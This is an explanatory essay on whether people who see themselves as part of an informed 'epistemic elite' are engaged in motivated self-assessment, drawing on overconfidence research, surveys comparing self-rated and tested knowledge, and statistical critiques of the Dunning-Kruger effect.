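# Is the idea of an "epistemic elite" a form of motivated self-assessment?

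## What the claim says and what would show it true

The epistemic elite framing is the claim that only a select group of people holds informed opinions on some matter, which can be as broad as politics or as narrow as interest rates. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) People who make this claim usually count themselves in the group, which invites suspicion. They may be right about what they know, but they may also be engaged in motivated self-assessment, which means judging one's own knowledge more favourably than the evidence supports out of a wish to think well of oneself or look good to others.

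Blunt versions of the framing are easy to find. *Reviving Expertise in a Populist Age*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, quotes the Georgetown professor Jason Brennan as saying of politics that "some people know a lot, most people know nothing". Brennan proposes epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to the knowledgeable. A milder version is the advice to start from "elite common sense", roughly the views that a broad coalition of trustworthy people would hold. People can take either position without flattering themselves. A plumber who says that only epidemiologists have informed views about epidemics is using the same framing, and it doesn't obviously flatter the plumber.

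The phrase "epistemic elite" has no agreed definition and appears mostly in political theory, in criticism of rule by experts. In *Architects and Engineers* (2021), the political theorist Alfred Moore uses "epistemic elites" for the experts in a technocracy, a system in which claims to expertise justify political power, and contrasts them with ordinary people. Calloni (2026), in *Democracy's Discontent*, uses the phrase differently, in discussing "sophocracy", a coinage for an order in which the means of knowing things pass into private hands. Her main case is the investor Peter Thiel. An elite of this kind has to control the channels through which people learn, but need not know more than they do. Both writers are concerned with power, and neither usage settles whether the people who put themselves in the informed group belong there.

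### Elites and experts

One problem is that "epistemic elite" can mean knowing more than other people, holding a credential or having high status. The economist Robin Hanson distinguishes these in several blog posts. In *Yet More Elites Vs Experts*, on Overcoming Bias, he defines experts as the people who "know and do the most on particular valuable topics" and elites as the people with the highest status. He says elites themselves decide who has that status, largely through gossip, based on a mix of wealth, intelligence, looks, achievement, celebrity and other factors. The same person can play either role at different times.

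Hanson's examples of people changing roles are the most useful part. In *Experts Versus Elites*, an earlier Overcoming Bias post, he describes a scientist who wins a Nobel Prize and starts writing opinion pieces. He also describes a conference speaker who keeps to her own subject during a talk, then joins a panel and discusses whatever comes up. He suspects the audience likes the panel at least as much. In another example, a journalist who has written a popular science book answers questions as if he were a scientist. These are one blogger's observations, and he offers no data on how common such cases are. But they show how a person can go from thinking "I know a lot about X" to thinking "I am the kind of person whose opinions are informed" without noticing the change.

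Credentials make the slide easier because they are evidence of both expertise and general impressiveness. The writer Rob Henderson, whom Hanson quotes in *Elite Confidence*, also on Overcoming Bias, lists credentials among the signs of an expert. He adds that elite institutions screen for being broadly impressive, which is why educational pedigree matters to elites as well. As evidence of expertise, a credential is also limited to a particular field and time. A degree in labour economics from 1995 is weak evidence that its holder understands monetary policy today.

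Self-perceived expertise is how much a person says they know about a subject. Tested knowledge is what they get right on questions with known answers. A trained expert has the degree, post or professional experience that a field treats as expertise, regardless of how they rate themselves. The idea of an "epistemic elite" is about knowledge, so it has to be judged by tested knowledge or something close to it. Titles and large followings are only proxies for that knowledge.

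Mitchell and Tetlock (2025) say in *Psychological elitism* that deferring to elites makes sense when the qualities that gave them their status also help them understand the matter at hand. A trained lawyer, for instance, will probably give better advice than a non-lawyer on how to incorporate a business. They add that people often claim elite status without proof of this connection, and they put the burden on claimants to show that they are better at the relevant task.

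Their main target, though, is a narrower group, the psychologists and commentators who say they can see the hidden motives behind other people's opinions. A critic who says people think they are informed only because it flatters them is making that sort of claim, and may be flattering himself too. Mitchell and Tetlock recommend epistemic parity, which means starting an inquiry by giving the two groups' explanations equal weight, then letting the evidence favor either one. Here, the inquiry would start by giving equal weight to a woman's claim that she knows more and a critic's claim that she would merely like to think so.

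### Three ways to be overconfident

Suppose this woman takes a 100-question test on public affairs. She gets 70 right but guesses that she got 80. Overestimation means believing that one's score or ability is higher than it is, and she has overestimated her score by 10 points.

She also thinks the average score was 60, when it was 75. So she believes she is 20 points above the average and is in fact 5 points below it. This is overplacement, believing one ranks higher among other people than one does. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), give a formula for it, which compares a person with one randomly selected other test-taker. With the average in that role, it reads:

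Overplacement = (her guess at her own score − her guess at the average) − (her actual score − the actual average)

For her that is (80 − 60) − (70 − 75), or 25 points. Subtracting the actual difference means that a person who really is better than others does not count as overconfident for believing it. If she had really been 20 points ahead, as she believed, her overplacement would have been zero. Of the 25 points, 10 come from misjudging herself and 15 from misjudging everybody else.

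Overprecision is being more certain that one's beliefs are right than their accuracy warrants. On ten of the questions she put her confidence at 90%, and she got seven of them right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so answers held at 90% should be right 90% of the time. Hers fell 20 points short. (Calibration is separate from resolution, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.)

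Ten answers are a small sample, however, and a perfectly calibrated person would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by bad luck alone. Moore and Healy also point out a deeper problem with asking about confidence one answer at a time. Someone who is too sure that an answer is right shows overprecision and overestimation at once, so the method cannot distinguish the two. Asking about the score on the whole test can separate them. If she had said she was 90% sure that her score lay between 58 and 62, she would have been far too certain and would also have underestimated her score.

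A person can also make one of the three errors while making the opposite of another. Suppose a man scores 90, guesses that he scored 85, and thinks the average was 70 when it was 85. He underestimates himself by 5 points but still overplaces himself by 10, because he underrates everyone else's performance more than his own. This may also be true of some people who use the elite framing. Moore and Healy complain that researchers have routinely assumed the three forms share the same psychological causes. If they don't, anyone citing evidence that people are "overconfident" needs to specify which kind.

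Placement matters most for this framing because "only a select group" is a claim about rank. But "informed" is also a claim about how much someone knows. Someone can correctly place herself in the top 1% on a question where even the top 1% are mostly guessing, and still be far too certain of her answer.

### What "motivated" means, and what else could explain the error

The standard definition of a motive in this literature is broad: "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task" (Kunda, 1990, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*). Kunda separates accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. According to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), most researchers now reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where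 a directional goal is strong and outweighs the wish to be accurate. The self-assessment at issue here is of that kind, and the answer the person wants is "I am one of the informed".

Kunda argues that people can't believe something just because they want to. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough evidence for it. Their motive affects how they search for that evidence. Someone who wants to believe he will do well academically may recall his past successes more readily than his failures, without realising that he also has memories that would support the opposite view. A pundit could review his old predictions in the same way and be sincerely impressed by them. The account also implies that he should have less room to do this when the record is public and unambiguous.

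Several rival explanations produce the same inflated self-rating with no wish behind it.

People may rate themselves above average because they have too little information about others. Suppose everyone expects a normal score on a quiz to be 50, but the quiz turns out to be easy and everyone gets 90. Each person knows their own score fairly well but has to guess everyone else's. They might reasonably conclude that the quiz was easier than expected and that they also did rather well, and so guess that the others scored perhaps 75. Everyone then believes they are above average. Moore and Healy base their theory on this gap in information, as do Moore and Small (2007). On a hard quiz, the same reasoning leads people to place themselves below average, which a simple wish to feel superior does not obviously explain. Chambers and Windschitl argue more generally in *Biases in Social Comparative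 Judgments* (2004) that limits on how people process information can make them rate themselves above average even without a motive to do so.

A person may also lack the skill needed to see their own errors. Someone who has never learned how sampling error works cannot tell that they have misread a poll. They rate their reading as sound because it passes every check they know how to run.

Statistical noise can also make people look overconfident. Suppose a man who usually scores 70 gets unlucky questions, scores 60, and guesses that he scored 70. He looks 10 points overconfident. With lucky questions, he would have scored 80, guessed 70 and looked modest. A researcher who sorts people by score will get a disproportionate number of unlucky people in the bottom group, and will find "overestimation" there even if nobody has a distorted view of themselves.

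Sometimes the person is right, and it would be odd to look for a hidden cause of their belief before checking whether it is accurate.

It is hard to distinguish motivated reasoning from reasoning based on prior beliefs. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s showed that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained by people merely drawing on what they already believed. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the current form of this objection as the "observational equivalence" problem. People often already believe what they want to be true, so both accounts predict the same behaviour. For example, a woman who gets a poor score and dismisses the test as a bad one may be protecting her pride, or she may be drawing a reasonable inference from twenty years of good results. She would do and say the same thing in either case. Hanson's suggestion in *Elite Confidence* that prestige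 makes people more sure of themselves is ambiguous in the same way, since years of attentive audiences could feed their vanity or could seem to them like evidence that their confidence is justified.

### Four questions

Whether the framing is motivated self-assessment is therefore four questions, which can have different answers. For example, whether a person is vain doesn't determine whether they are correct.

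Whether people who call themselves informed overrate their knowledge is the easiest of the four questions to investigate. Researchers can compare self-ratings with test scores, test trained experts in their own fields, and check dated forecasts against what happened. These methods can establish the size of the error, its direction and which of the three forms it takes. They can also show that people rated themselves accurately, and a fair inquiry has to allow for that result. They cannot establish the cause, because pride, ignorance or luck could each produce the same 10-point gap. To help with this, researchers can use statistical models to estimate how large a gap to expect when no motive is present.

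Testing whether a motive is the cause requires different evidence, from experiments that change what people want to believe, or when they come to want it, while keeping their information the same. Little and Nunnari (2025) set out the logic for political beliefs in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*. In one approach, researchers give people a signal of known reliability, use the laws of probability to work out how much they should change their minds, and look for departures from that amount. In another, researchers compare reactions to good and bad news of equal strength. The drawback is that these experiments are artificial, since real information seldom comes with a known error rate.

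Little and Nunnari prefer to vary the order in which people learn things, since a rational learner should reach the same conclusion whatever the order. In a study of self-assessment, one group would learn their test scores and then read about the test's strengths and flaws, while another group would read first and learn their scores afterwards, so both would finish with the same information. If low scorers who learned their scores first think worse of the test than low scorers who read first, the wish to discount it is a likely reason. Memory could also explain the difference, because people tend to remember best whatever comes first or last. Mitchell and Tetlock are more pessimistic and doubt that experiments can often rule out all explanations but one.

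The motive may also shape people's standard for being informed. A man who reads four newspapers a day may think being informed means following events, while an econometrician may think it means knowing how to read a regression table. Each could describe his own abilities accurately and still conclude that he belongs to a small minority. An ordinary knowledge test wouldn't detect the motive's effect on the standard, because the researcher who wrote the test has already chosen one. Better evidence would be that people give more weight to a skill after learning that they are good at it. A correlation between the two isn't enough, since people also work at things they already think important. An experiment also can't show which standard is right. Hutmacher and colleagues make that point about rationality, where researchers can find out whether people follow a given rule but not whether they ought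 to, and the same applies to standards for being informed.

Even if a motive is at work, no survey or experiment can show whether it discredits the framing, because that is a question about what follows from the facts. A surgeon may believe she is the best in her hospital because she badly wants to be, and still be right. Philosophical argument can show whether learning of a motive gives anyone a reason to trust a claim less, and whether that reason remains once someone has checked the claim directly.

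## Surveys that set self-rated knowledge beside test scores

The simplest way to find out whether people overrate their knowledge is to ask them to rate it, test them and compare the results. Researchers ask in different ways, which accounts for some of the disagreement between their findings. Some ask for a confidence figure with every answer ("I'm 80% sure"), which puts confidence and accuracy in the same units. Others ask people to guess their score or rank. Still others ask for a general rating, such as how much people know about politics on a scale from 0 to 10.

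A general self-rating can't be converted directly into an expected test score. A man who rates his knowledge 7 and then gets 4 out of 10 questions right hasn't necessarily overestimated what he knows, because the questions may have been hard and he never predicted he would get 7 right. Researchers can use such ratings to check whether people who rate themselves higher also score higher, but they can't easily measure how far off anyone's rating is.

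### Nine statements about farming

In *Do opinion leaders know more?*, Gabriel and Bitsch (2026) surveyed 2,022 German adults online in autumn 2023, with quotas to match the population by age, gender and region. Each person judged nine statements about farming, four true and five false, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certain).

On average, people got 64% right and were 70% sure, an overconfidence of 6 points. All of this overconfidence came from three false statements. For example, only 41% correctly rejected the claim that a German farmer can now feed more than 1,000 people, but average confidence was 66%. On the other six statements, people were, if anything, slightly underconfident. A different mix of statements could have doubled the average overconfidence or made it disappear.

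Gabriel and Bitsch also counted any respondent within 5 points of perfect calibration as acceptably calibrated. Afterwards they asked respondents how they thought they had done compared with the German population.

| Group | People | Thought they beat half the population | Thought they beat 75% | Thought they beat 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 1,045 | 80.7% | 30.1% | 5.2% |
| Acceptably calibrated | 398 | 70.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
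| Underconfident | 579 | 52.1% | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| Everyone | 2,022 | 70.4% | 20.2% | 2.9% |

The small size of the middle group is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems. With nine statements, one lucky answer moves a score by 11 points, which is more than the width of the acceptable band. A perfectly calibrated person who was 70% sure of every answer would land in that band only about 27% of the time. But luck would put such a person in the underconfident group more often than in the overconfident one, so it doesn't explain why the overconfident outnumber the underconfident by almost two to one.

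The rankings are more relevant to the idea of an epistemic elite. About 70% of respondents put themselves in the top half, which is too many, but only 20% put themselves in the top quarter and 3% in the top tenth, which is too few. Most of them didn't claim to belong to a select minority.

Gabriel and Bitsch asked people five questions about whether others listen to them, such as how often friends come to them for advice on farming and food. They call the high scorers "opinion leaders", though the label is based entirely on what people say about themselves. The top fifth (404 people) were 77% sure of their test answers on average and got 64% right. The bottom fifth, who say they mostly listen, were 64% sure and got 63% right, so their confidence almost matched their accuracy. The opinion leaders also ranked themselves much higher against the rest of the country.

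A regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with opinion leadership while holding the others fixed, gave similar results. Together, the factors accounted for 47% of the variation in opinion leadership. Use of traditional media (a standardised coefficient of 0.39) and online media (0.37) had the strongest associations, followed by confidence (0.24). Knowing farmers personally (0.11) and having farming experience (0.07) were also associated with opinion leadership, though more weakly, so opinion leaders may have had some grounds for speaking up. The coefficient for the test score was 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero.

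The test hardly separated people who know about farming from people who don't, so this result doesn't prove that opinion leaders know no more about farming than anyone else. Individual scores had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 14.8 percentage points. If all respondents had been equally likely to get each statement right, luck alone would have produced a spread of about 15.4 points, based on the published success rates for the nine statements. It would therefore be surprising if any group had stood out. Some people may also tend to answer "true" whatever the statement, which could have hidden real differences. The test's weakness also lowers the correlation between confidence and score, which was only 0.07. The evidence that opinion leaders were overconfident is stronger, because it concerns only these particular answers, and they were 13 points surer of them than they should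 have been.

### People who think most others are wrong

Opposing a scientific consensus is closer to the elite framing than giving friends advice about food is, since the opponent often has to believe he understands something that most scientists have missed. Nicholas Light and colleagues examined such people in five studies, published in *Science Advances* in 2022. *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (Dolan, 2022) describes the design. In the first two studies, the researchers asked each of 3,249 US adults about one of seven issues: climate change, genetically modified (GM) foods, nuclear power, vaccination, evolution, the Big Bang or homeopathy. People rated their understanding of the issue on a seven-point scale from "vague" to "thorough", then answered 34 true-or-false questions about science in general. Those who opposed the consensus more strongly tended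 to claim a better understanding and to score worse.

Light and colleagues tested people on uncontroversial facts, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses. Marginal Revolution's *Confidently Wrong* (2025), a blog post on the research, points out that this avoided the circularity of counting disagreement with scientists as a lack of knowledge. However, it also meant that the test and the self-rating covered different subjects. A retired engineer might understand nuclear power as well as he says and still not know how many legs an insect has. A study of 501 people in July 2020 matched the two more closely. Participants rated their understanding of how a COVID-19 vaccine would work, and 6 of the 23 test questions were about COVID-19. Again, the people least willing to be vaccinated claimed to understand more but tended to know less. The researchers found a similar pattern that September among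 another 695 people, whom they asked about measures such as masks, even after adjusting for political identity.

People risk nothing by claiming a thorough understanding, so in the third study Light and colleagues let 1,173 adults bet on whether they would score above average on the science test. Stronger opponents of the consensus tended to earn less, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. Marginal Revolution concludes that these people weren't merely boasting, because they bet money on their scores. That seems right, but the bets don't show whether their mistake was honest or wishful. On Kunda's account, people who reason their way to a flattering conclusion really believe it, so they would presumably bet on it too.

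The pattern has large exceptions. Light says in Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds* that the team did not find the pattern for climate change, evolution or the Big Bang. He suggests that when people know their own political or religious group feels strongly about an issue, they may not think much about how well they understand it.

Brown (2026), in *When 1,173 US adults in a 2022 study could bet…*, also notes that in the first two studies the researchers excluded everyone who fully agreed with the consensus, which left 2,133 people. The results therefore don't show how the firmest supporters of science rate themselves. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023) reports high self-ratings among strong supporters as well as strong opponents. In *Examining the Gap between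 Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* (2016), people who felt they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists about GM food and global warming, the reverse of Light's finding. Feeling well informed may have more to do with holding a strong opinion than with which side the opinion is on.

In 2018, Michael Hall and Kaitlin Raimi studied "belief superiority", the belief that one's own view is more correct than other people's, which differs from being confident in that view. According to Stafford (2018), writing for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, the top of their scale read "Totally correct (mine is the only correct view)", and this wording is close to the idea of an epistemic elite. Hall and Raimi recruited Americans online, asked about political issues such as terrorism and civil liberties or the redistribution of wealth, and gave them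 multiple-choice quizzes on the same issues. People with the most belief superiority had the largest gaps between what they thought they knew and what they knew, while people with the least tended to underestimate their knowledge.

Someone can have a large gap between self-rated and tested knowledge and still score well, though. A woman who thinks she knows far more than others about civil liberties, and in fact knows somewhat more, would show a gap but still be right that she is better informed. Hall and Raimi's result is evidence that people who claim to know more than others overstate the difference, but it leaves open whether they are sometimes right that they know more.

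The researchers also offered people a choice of news articles, half of which supported the reader's own view. Those high in belief superiority chose more of the articles that agreed with them. Neuroscience News' *People Who Claim Superior Beliefs Exaggerate Their Own Knowledge*, which reprints the University of Michigan's announcement, adds that these participants readily admitted this when asked. So they were not deceiving themselves about their reading habits, even if they may have been about their knowledge.

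Hall and Raimi then told some participants that they had scored badly on the quiz, or that people with views like theirs usually did. This lowered belief superiority, and there was some evidence, which Stafford calls mixed, that it made people more willing to read the other side. In its announcement, the university emphasizes that people still claimed superiority after the feedback. Both can be true, since someone can stop thinking his view is "the only correct view" and still think it is better than most.

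### Rating oneself before and after a quiz

In *Do Citizens Know What They Don't Know?*, Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé examine whether people would work out how well they did on a quiz without feedback. They surveyed 700 Americans in July 2020, of whom 543 passed both attention checks and entered the main analysis. Everyone took a 10-question quiz on US politics and rated their own political knowledge from 0 to 10. Half gave the rating before the quiz and half afterwards, without hearing their score.

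The average rating was 6.65 and the average score about 4.5. Taking the quiz first lowered the average rating only a little, from 6.83 to 6.47. The drop was clearest among people who got 5 or 6 questions right, at 0.73 points. Among people who got 4 or fewer right, it was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé take this as support for the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people are overconfident because they lack the skill to see their own errors.

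The drop came from men, whose average fell from 7.18 to 6.57, while women's stayed at 6.3. Ideology made a bigger difference. Conservatives rated themselves 8.10 on average and got 4.1 questions right, while liberals rated themselves 6.44 and got 6.8 right. Conservatives with two or fewer correct answers rated themselves higher than liberals with eight or more.

That last result is odd enough that careless answering may be partly to blame. The ideology scale ran from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), and high numbers on the self-rating scale meant high knowledge. A person who clicked the high end of every scale and guessed at the quiz would look like an ignorant and very confident conservative. The attention checks should have removed some of these people, but perhaps not all. In addition, 55.8% of the sample admitted looking things up online during the survey, although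 the question didn't specify the quiz. Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé are wary of calling any group overconfident, since the liberals may have been too modest.

Hall and Smith (2026), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, found something very different among 1,985 students in an introductory politics course over 11 semesters. (This is Alexander Hall, not the Hall of the belief superiority research.) The students averaged about 60% on a 42-question test and rated their own knowledge modestly, in line with their scores. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, reports that taking the test before or after the self-rating made no significant difference. Hall and Smith's explanation is that the students' ratings were low to begin with.

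Part of the difference may lie in the scale, since it's easier to be modest when the top rating means more. For these students a 10 meant feeling capable of running a presidential campaign, whereas for Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé's respondents it meant knowing "very much". In one of their calculations of overconfidence, Hall and Smith also sorted students into fifths by self-rating and into fifths by score, then subtracted one position from the other. If both rankings cover the same students, the average difference will be near zero even if every student has an inflated view of himself. The modest ratings and the lack of any effect from the test are therefore better evidence for their conclusion than the average gap is.

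Hall and Smith's explanation is that people overrate themselves when asked about a test they have just taken but are humbler when asked about politics in general. Studies that ask about the test itself fit this explanation. In one, described by a researcher in Social Science Space (2022), 1,209 people took a politics quiz and said how well they thought they had done. About 70% were overconfident. But Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé asked about politics in general and still got high ratings, so the explanation can't be complete. Being in a classroom may also have helped keep the students humble.

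### How loosely feeling informed and being informed go together

Self-ratings still have some value. Samuel Borislow and Daniel Bartels, of the University of Chicago's business school, asked 390 people how much they knew about everyday products such as cars, wine and laundry detergent, then quizzed them. Chicago Booth Review's *Think You're an Expert?*, the school's own account of the research (which appeared in a journal in March 2026), reports that felt and tested expertise were "only moderately related". Some people who felt like experts did badly, and some who did well hadn't thought they knew much. Someone who claims to know about wine is therefore a better bet for advice on it than a person chosen at random, but not by as much as the claim suggests.

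Self-rated expertise and actual expertise were also linked to different behaviour. In another of the five studies, 335 people chose between two cars or two wines and could pick two extra features to consider. Those who did well on the test more often chose features that take knowledge to interpret, such as a wine's aroma, while those who felt knowledgeable leaned towards features that anyone can compare, such as price. In further studies, people who felt expert were less likely to take advice or look for more information. That might be sensible for real experts, but it deprives people who only feel expert of the most obvious way to discover that they aren't.

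The gap between what people think they know and what they do know may not shrink steadily as they learn more. Lackner and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes*, used four large surveys of scientific knowledge from Europe and the United States, which according to the magazine Nautilus spanned 30 years. When people failed to give the right answer, the researchers treated a wrong answer as a sign of overconfidence and "I don't know" as the humble reply, rather than asking people to rate themselves. By this measure, overconfidence peaked among people with middling knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes to science.

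The two teams measured different things, so this result need not contradict Light and colleagues, who found the worst scores and the highest self-ratings at the same extreme of opinion. A person who knows almost nothing about genetics may say "I don't know" to most questions about it, while someone who has read a few articles may answer them all. Light's participants could choose only true or false, so they had no way to say they didn't know. A weakness of Lackner's measure is that a wrong answer may come from someone who knows he is guessing. Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé cite research suggesting that men guess more readily than women when unsure, and this measure would count that habit as confidence.

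If Lackner and colleagues are right, people with partial knowledge of a subject are the most likely to wrongly count themselves among the informed. They do know more than many others, so their sense of being ahead has a basis. More teaching may help. In *Calibrating Confidence*, Jansa, Ringsmuth and Smith surveyed students before and after a semester of civic education. Knowledge and confidence both rose, and the gap between them shrank on average.

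### The cause of the gap, and the fairness of the questions

Surveys can show that people are overconfident without showing why. The German opinion leaders may speak up because they are confident, or they may have grown confident because friends keep asking them things, and Gabriel and Bitsch say their data can't show which. Similarly, Brown points out that knowing little might lead people to oppose scientific consensus, or opposing it might lead them to stop learning. Raimi attributes people's preference for articles they agree with to a motive, the good feeling of having their beliefs confirmed. But someone sincerely convinced that the other side is wrong also has little reason to read its articles. Some of the gap between self-ratings and scores can also be statistical noise.

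The test questions can also be flawed. Political quizzes mostly ask about offices and institutions, and a person can know those but understand little about how a tax cut works, or the reverse. A reader who went through Hall and Raimi's supplementary materials commented under Stafford's article that some "correct" answers came from a single opinion poll, and that another poll would have given a different answer. In Light and colleagues' test, "true" is the correct answer to the statement that the oxygen we breathe comes from plants. A marine biologist might object, because the ocean produces about half of the world's oxygen, much of it from plankton that are not plants.

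One of the nine German statements, that about 30% of Germany's land area is used for agriculture, has a similar problem. Gabriel and Bitsch count it as true, but farmland covers about half of the country. The German wording may have referred to arable land alone, which covers about a third. Under the English wording, a respondent who knew the real figure and was certain of it would have answered "false" with 100% confidence and been scored as overconfident.

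## What statistical models show about rating oneself above average

Some of the overrating in surveys would be there even if nobody had a flattering view of themselves. To work out how much, researchers model imaginary people who have no wish to look good and who, in some models, also make no mistakes in reasoning, then calculate how those people would rate themselves. If their ratings match those of real people, the real ratings alone aren't evidence of vanity.

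### Unskilled and unaware

In four studies published in 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested undergraduates on logical reasoning, grammar or humour and asked them to rank themselves against other students. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low.

Kruger and Dunning argued that low scorers often fail to notice their mistakes because recognizing a wrong answer often takes the same skill as getting the right one. A student who doesn't know a rule of grammar, for example, will also miss the error when she checks her work. This is the Dunning–Kruger effect, which Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé thought they saw in their politics quiz. Low scorers usually rate themselves below high scorers, but by much less than the gap in their scores. People often misread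 the effect as meaning that the ignorant are surer of themselves than the knowledgeable.

Within a few years, critics objected that the same graph would appear even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging their own ability. A loose relationship between ratings and scores, plus a general tendency to rate oneself a bit high, is enough to produce it.

Suppose that people put themselves at the 65th percentile on average, that their ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with their true percentile, and that ratings and true percentiles have the same spread. Then the average rating at any level of skill is:

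Self-rating = 65 + 0.3 × (true percentile − 50)

The bottom quarter has an average true percentile of 12.5, so it rates itself at about the 54th. The top quarter, at 87.5, rates itself at about the 76th. The unskilled therefore rate themselves 41 points too high and the skilled 11 points too low, although everyone follows the same rule and nobody has a special deficit. Kruger and Dunning's low scorers rated themselves higher than this, but a weaker correlation would account for that. With a correlation of 0.1, the bottom quarter would rate itself at the 61st percentile.

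Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two measures go together only loosely, people with an extreme value on one tend to have a less extreme value on the other. The general tilt then decides which end of the scale looks foolish:

| Average self-rating | Bottom quarter's rating | Bottom quarter's error | Top quarter's rating | Top quarter's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65th percentile | 54th | 41 too high | 76th | 11 too low |
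| 50th percentile | 39th | 26 too high | 61st | 26 too low |
| 35th percentile | 24th | 11 too high | 46th | 41 too low |

The last row describes a task so hard that most people assume they are worse than average at it. On such a task, the best performers should misjudge their standing the most. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman reported this pattern in 2006, and it is difficult to explain if these errors come mainly from unskilled people's lack of insight into their own performance.

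The strength of this objection depends on why the correlation between scores and self-ratings is low. If the test is short and noisy, some people in the bottom quarter are better than their scores indicate, and the gap is partly measurement error. But if people have little idea where they stand, low scorers really do overrate themselves by 41 points, and the critics have refuted only Kruger and Dunning's explanation of why.

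### Later tests, and Dunning's replies

In 2016 Edward Nuhfer and colleagues plotted random numbers on the usual graph and got a pattern much like the published ones. The following year they used other methods to analyse the self-ratings and science literacy scores of 1,154 people. They concluded that self-ratings generally reflect real competence, and that experts judge themselves more accurately than novices. The finding about experts partly supports Kruger and Dunning.

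In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested whether people of low ability are worse at judging their own intelligence. If they are, their self-ratings should be more scattered than other people's, and the line relating self-ratings to ability should bend. Random error combined with a general tendency to rate oneself too highly would produce neither pattern. The 929 participants took an intelligence test made up of pattern puzzles and rated their own intelligence. The scatter was about the same at every level of ability, and the line was almost perfectly straight. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect may exist for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier researchers had reported.

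Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths reached a conclusion closer to Dunning's in 2021. In their model, people start with an expectation of how well they will do, get an imperfect sense of whether each answer was right, and combine the two by the rules of probability. Their estimates stay close to the starting expectation, so low scorers guess too high and high scorers too low, even if everyone is equally good at spotting errors. But when the researchers tested large groups on grammar and logic, the model fitted better if they assumed that low scorers were worse at spotting errors. In 2022, a team led by Robert McIntosh concluded that unskilled people have less information about their performance but handle it as well as skilled people do.

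Dunning has replied to the statistical critics more than once. He and his co-authors estimated how noisy their tests were, corrected for it, and found that most of the low scorers' overrating remained. Noise also can't easily explain an experiment in the original studies, in which Kruger and Dunning gave some students a short lesson in logic. Low scorers who had the lesson became more accurate in judging how they had done on a test they had already taken. The lesson changed what they knew without changing their scores, so the result is good evidence that skill helps people judge themselves. But the critics can reproduce most of the famous graph without any such effect.

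The weak relationship between self-ratings and true standing matters for anyone who claims to be among the informed, whatever its cause. Suppose both follow a bell curve, again with a correlation of 0.3. Of the quarter of people who rate themselves highest, about 38% would belong in the top quarter, compared with 25% of people chosen at random. The claim is therefore some evidence of being well informed, but most people who make it would be wrong.

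### Hard subjects and easy ones

People tend to overestimate their own scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Overplacement, by contrast, is most common on easy tests.

Moore and Healy's theory, that people know more about their own performance than about other people's, explains both. Suppose everyone expects a score of 50 on a quiz, but the quiz is very hard and everyone gets 10. Each person has a fair sense of how badly they did and guesses 15 for themselves. They know less about how the others did, so they guess 25 for them. Everyone has overestimated their own score by 5 points but believes they are 10 points below average.

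If people find following the news easy and pricing government bonds hard, they should overestimate how they compare with others on politics in general and underestimate how they compare on bonds. Someone could therefore count themselves among the informed minority on politics but defer to specialists on bonds, even if neither vanity nor modesty influenced their judgment.

### Why most people can reasonably think they are above average

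*Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) argues that a majority of people can rank themselves above average even if every one of them reasons perfectly, because people are uncertain how good they are. On this argument, 70% of people could put themselves in the top half without any of them making a mistake in reasoning.

Their standard illustration is about drivers. Take 240 drivers, 80 of low skill, 80 of medium skill and 80 of high skill, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 47/80, 9/16 and 1/20. Nobody knows their own skill at the start. After the period, the records look like this:

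| Skill | Drivers | Had an accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 47 | 33 |
| Medium | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| High | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Total | 240 | 96 | 144 |

144 of the 240 drivers, or 60%, have a clean record. Of those 144, 76 are highly skilled, so each driver with a clean record should put the chance of being in the top third at 76/144, or 53%. This means 60% of drivers correctly believe that they are each more likely than not to be in the top third. Each of the other 96 drivers should put the chance at 4/96, or 4%, so the average over all 240 is exactly one third. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007), a draft of the argument, uses starker accident chances (4/5, 2/5 and 0), which raise the figure for drivers with a clean record to 56%.

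A ranking also leaves out how sure a person is, and it can be ambiguous even about their best guess. The same draft gives the example of a woman who knows that reaction times in the population are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 second, but is unsure of her own. She could reasonably place herself in the eighth decile (counting up from the slowest) based on her most likely time, the seventh based on the median of her beliefs, or the sixth based on the mean.

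There is a limit to how many people can make such claims without error, and it takes only a line or two to derive. Let a share *c* of the population be at least *q* sure of being in the top share *x*. If their confidence is justified, at least a fraction *q* of them really are in the top *x*. They make up at least *q* × *c* of the population, and they can't outnumber the places available:

*q* × *c* ≤ *x*, and therefore *c* ≤ *x* / *q*

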